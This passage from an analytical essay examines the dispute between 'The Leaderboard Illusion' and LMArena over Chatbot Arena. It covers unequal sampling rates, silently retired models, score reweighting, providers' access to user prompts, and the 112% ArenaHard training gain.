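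The two figures may not measure the same thing. Every battle has two places, and Singh and colleagues estimate the share of places that each group filled. In *Celebrating Community Impact*, LMArena describes its figure as "nearly 41% of battles involving an open model", and a battle involves an open model even if the other one is proprietary. If that wording is exact and pairing was random, open models filled only about 23% of the places. If they had filled 38.6%, about 62% of battles would have involved one. Either LMArena worded its figure loosely and the two sides roughly agree, or open models received even less data than Singh and colleagues thought.

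Open models made up about half of the 243 models on the leaderboard, so their 38.6% share is less than proportional. The average open-source model received about two fifths as much data as the average proprietary one. LMArena's correction doesn't affect that comparison.

### Which models users see

For each provider, Singh and colleagues looked for the highest sampling rate that any of its models reached on a single day, using the battles they had scraped between January and March 2025. Some of the results:

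| Provider | Model | Status | Scraped battles that day | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma | unreleased | 52 of 152 | 34% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | public | 34 of 100 | 34% |
| xAI | anonymous-test | unreleased | 22 of 100 | 22% |
| Meta | gaia | unreleased | 27 of 151 | 18% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | public | 29 of 179 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | public | 24 of 182 | 13% |
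| Cohere | grapefruit-polar-bear | unreleased | 18 of 165 | 11% |
| Allen AI | Tülu 3 8B | public | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | margherita-plain | unreleased | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

These samples are small, so a model that appeared in 34 of 100 battles could have a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 44%. The highest of many noisy daily rates is also likely to be too high, just as the best of many private scores is. This probably inflates Google's figure more than Reka's, because Google had far more models in the scrape. But noise of this size can't produce a tenfold difference.

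LMArena doesn't deny the difference. It explains that it shows the newest models more often so that their scores settle quickly, and the best models more often because users ask for them. The table partly supports this explanation. GPT-4.5's sampling rate peaked the day after the date in its name, and most of the other high rates belong to unreleased models. Old proprietary models got no special treatment. Claude 3 Opus never rose above 1.7%, the lowest peak of any model in the scrape. However, Reka's model was also unreleased and appeared a tenth as often as Google's, so being new evidently wasn't enough to get a high rate. LMArena may have been favouring models that were already scoring well, which would fit its explanation, but outsiders can't check this because it didn't publish the scores of unreleased models.

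Singh and colleagues object that these rates depart from the consistent sampling LMArena promised in its December 2024 policy. But in their appendix they cite the same policy as giving new models a higher weight, which weakens the objection.

Their other objection is better. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper in which the ranking's organisers set out its methods, had proposed a way of choosing pairs of models that would make the ranking settle faster. For each pair, a program estimates how uncertain the win rate is now and how uncertain it would be after one more vote. The bigger the expected improvement, the more often the pair meets. If σ² is the variance of the pair's estimated win rate and n is the number of times the two have met, the chance of choosing the pair is proportional to

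√(σ² / n) − √(σ² / (n + 1))

With equal variances, a pair of models that has been compared 100 times is about 31 times as likely to be sampled as a pair that has been compared 1,000 times. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that LMArena was using this rule on the live site.

The rule supports only one of LMArena's two reasons. Under the rule, a new model would appear often because it has few battles, without anyone deciding to favour it. A leading model would appear less once its score had settled, but LMArena wants to keep showing it for visitors' enjoyment. That makes some sense, since the voters are unpaid and might leave if they mostly saw mediocre models. But it also lets companies already at the top keep collecting more data than is needed to rank their models.

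LMArena's written policy has since moved towards equal treatment. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, a public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with adjustments "such as increased sampling for new and/or leading public models". By late October, Arena had deleted that example and kept only the general reference to adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". The newer wording would permit the same practice but gives providers less idea of what to expect. Neither version mentions the 2024 rule or gives any rates, and the uniform default covers only public models.

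### How many models LMArena had retired

LMArena's code listed 47 models as deprecated. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 public models as inactive, meaning that they averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. They put the share of inactive models at 87.8% for open-weight, 89% for open-source and 80% for proprietary models. (The appendix implies that the two open figures should be the other way round, which makes no difference to the argument.)

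The paper describes all 205 models as "silently deprecated", but this seems to be an overcount, because the three percentages, which together come to about 205 models, include officially listed ones. Without the official retirements, the total is roughly 167, still more than three times the length of the official list. LMArena disputed many of the paper's other numbers but didn't contest the counts.

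The overall retirement rate differs only modestly between open and proprietary models, and keeping about 11 more open models active would have closed the gap. Singh and colleagues also don't separate the effect of a model's licence from that of its age or score, and a leaderboard would normally drop old or weak models. The difference in official notice of retirement is much larger. LMArena had officially retired 30% of proprietary models but only 2.4% of open-weight ones, so nearly all the open models that disappeared did so without an announcement.

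Some models may have disappeared from battles without anyone deciding to retire them. The site gets a limited number of votes each day, and if new models and the top ten receive a large share, few are left for the others. Private variants count as new models, so a provider testing many of them can push older public models out of battles.

The December 2024 retirement criteria, as quoted in "The Leaderboard Illusion", were hard to apply consistently. LMArena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer members "and/or" if more than three providers offered a strictly better model at the same price or less. It isn't clear whether one condition was enough, or which price applied to an open model that several companies host.

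### Why a retired model can distort the ranking

Singh and colleagues used a simulation of four models, A to D, to show how a retirement affects the ranking when users' questions change. The models fight 1,000 battles consisting mostly of one task, then another 1,000 in which a second task gradually takes over. Model D is poor at the first task and much better at the second:

| | On the first task | On the second task |
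|---|---|---|
| D beats B | 10% | 80% |
| D beats C | 30% | 90% |
| D beats A | 40% | 20% |

If D leaves halfway, its score reflects only the task it was bad at, without the later wins over B and C that would have counted had it stayed. B and C also avoid the losses they would have had against D, while A misses out on easy wins. In the simulation, A and D ended up too low and B and C too high.

Singh and colleagues chose these extreme reversals to illustrate the problem, so the simulation doesn't show how wrong the real ranking was. But users' prompts did change. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In March 2026, LMArena also began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started counting those votes. According to Arena's changelog, these battles involve longer and harder prompts and more coding.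 Models that LMArena retired before March 2026 were never tested in them.

Singh and colleagues were also concerned that retirements could leave groups of models with no battles between them. In a second simulation, with seven models and 2,000 battles, restricting which models could be paired put the four weakest in the wrong order. They showed only that this could happen on Chatbot Arena, not that it had. LMArena keeps old battles against retired models in its calculations, so a new model is still linked to them through any opponent that has faced both.

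LMArena kept its promise to mark retired models, and since 15 June 2025 it has recorded the models it retires from battles in a public list. The criteria for retirement are looser in the 2026 policies, where they are only examples of why LMArena might retire a model. The minimum of 3,000 votes is gone, but the comparison of prices remains. LMArena has not adopted the proposal to retire equal proportions of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models.

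### What reweighting can correct

LMArena's general answer to complaints about sampling is that its calculation reweights battles so that scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities. It says this in both of its 2026 policies, including the latest.

The reweighting method goes back to Chiang and colleagues, and LMArena introduced an improved version on 23 July 2025. It gives common kinds of battle less weight and rare kinds more. Suppose a model beats opponent P 60% of the time and opponent Q 40% of the time, and 900 of its 1,000 battles are against P. Its raw win rate is 58%. If each battle against Q counts nine times as much, the rate becomes 50%, the same as if it had fought each opponent equally often. Without reweighting, LMArena could accidentally inflate a model's score by pairing it often with opponents that suit it. Reweighting removes that problem, which is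 a good reason not to assume that a high sampling rate raises a model's score.

Reweighting works less well when some pairs of models have very few votes. The data that Chiang and colleagues published include 3,053 votes comparing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 2.1, but only 30 comparing Gemini Pro with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. To give the two pairs equal influence, each vote on the rarer pair would have to count about 100 times as much, and a win rate based on 30 votes has a standard error of nine percentage points. According to Arena's changelog, reweighting widens the confidence intervals and produces more ties.

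If two models have never been compared, there are no results between them to reweight. Chiang and colleagues' guarantee for estimated win rates requires every pair to have some chance of being compared, but a retired model has no chance of being compared with models released after its retirement. The Bradley-Terry model infers how such a pair would compare from their results against shared opponents. This is reasonable if strength against one opponent carries over to another, but there would be little need for reweighting if it always did.

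Reweighting also can't update old battles, and it may even make them matter more. In the four-model simulation, if every available pair met equally often, each pair that included D would end up with a third as many battles as each of the other pairs. Reweighting would then triple the influence of each of D's battles, which all date from the period when users mostly asked for the task D was bad at.

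LMArena's claim holds for the mix of opponents, provided that every pair of models keeps being matched and users keep making similar requests. It doesn't apply to data access, because a provider whose model appears in a third of battles receives a third of users' prompts, however little each vote counts afterwards.

### How prompts reach the providers

Many companies serve their models through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. When one of these models is in a battle, the user's prompt goes to the company's own servers, so the company can keep every prompt its models receive. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers has to rely on public data or ask LMArena for a sample of up to 20%.

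Cohere's API logged about 567,000 entries from LMArena in roughly six months, compared with the 43,729 battles the company obtained over a year under the 20% rule. Singh and colleagues also report that Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts when it had one variant in the Arena and 19.4% when it had three. The API logs don't include the users' votes or the rival model's answers, so each entry is less informative than a full battle.

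"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates from counts of battles, not company records, that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Such estimates are reasonable for companies that run their own models, but probably too high for developers whose models run elsewhere. Open-weight developers can choose to offer an API, as Cohere does, so part of the inequality comes from how companies distribute their models rather than from LMArena's decisions.

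Old prompts are useful because users submit some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or about 9% including near-duplicates. In July 2025, LMArena reduced the benefit of knowing the most common prompts by strengthening a filter that limits how many votes it keeps on them. The filter now removes about 10% of all votes.

### The 112% gain

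To test how much training on Arena data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the three training mixtures, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They trained each version for the same number of steps and didn't tune the settings. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

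| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The 112% is the relative gain from 23.5% to 49.9%, which is a rise of 26 percentage points. The same rise in real battles would add about 200 points on the Arena scale.

LMArena replied that the experiment's result came from ArenaHard rather than real battles, and so doesn't support any claim about Chatbot Arena. ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues defend using it because LMArena's own team published it, its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, and AI judges tend to agree with human ones. They kept the experiment's figure in the conference version but worded it more exactly.

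LMArena is right about the number. A high correlation across many models means that better models tend to do better on both tests, not that a model trained on Arena data will gain as much with human voters as it does with GPT-4o. The experiment also lacks a control trained on real conversations from another site, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from learning what Arena users ask and how much from seeing any ordinary chat, which a large company already has plenty of. If the Arena samples included answers from stronger models, the small model may have learned from those too, whereas a company's API logs contain only its own model's answers.

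LMArena's dismissal still goes too far. The jump with only 30% Arena data is large, general knowledge scores didn't improve, and practising on similar questions would be expected to help. LMArena's predecessor, LMSYS, expected this too, and in 2024 it gave the risk of overfitting as its reason for releasing only 20% of its vote data. But providers with their own APIs were already receiving all the prompts sent to their models.

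### What LMArena promised to share

In its mid-2025 policy, LMArena promised that from 1 July it would publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, so that anyone could reproduce the leaderboard. This would have answered several of the paper's complaints, because a complete record of battles shows how often each public model appeared and when it stopped appearing.

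The 2026 policies don't include the promise. Arena wrote in April that it releases "a fraction of the data", and in the next sentence that anyone can audit the leaderboard with what it has released. Outsiders can use a fraction of the data to check the method, but they can't reproduce the published scores exactly. They also can't work out how often each model appeared unless they know how LMArena chose the fraction.

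In 2024, LMSYS offered early data to any provider that asked, on the condition that the public would later get the same data. That condition was gone by mid-2025, and the 20% limit is absent from the 2026 policies. LMArena now says it shares conversation data with providers when it tests their unreleased models, to help them improve those models. It states no upper limit, and it makes no similar offer to developers that enter only public models.
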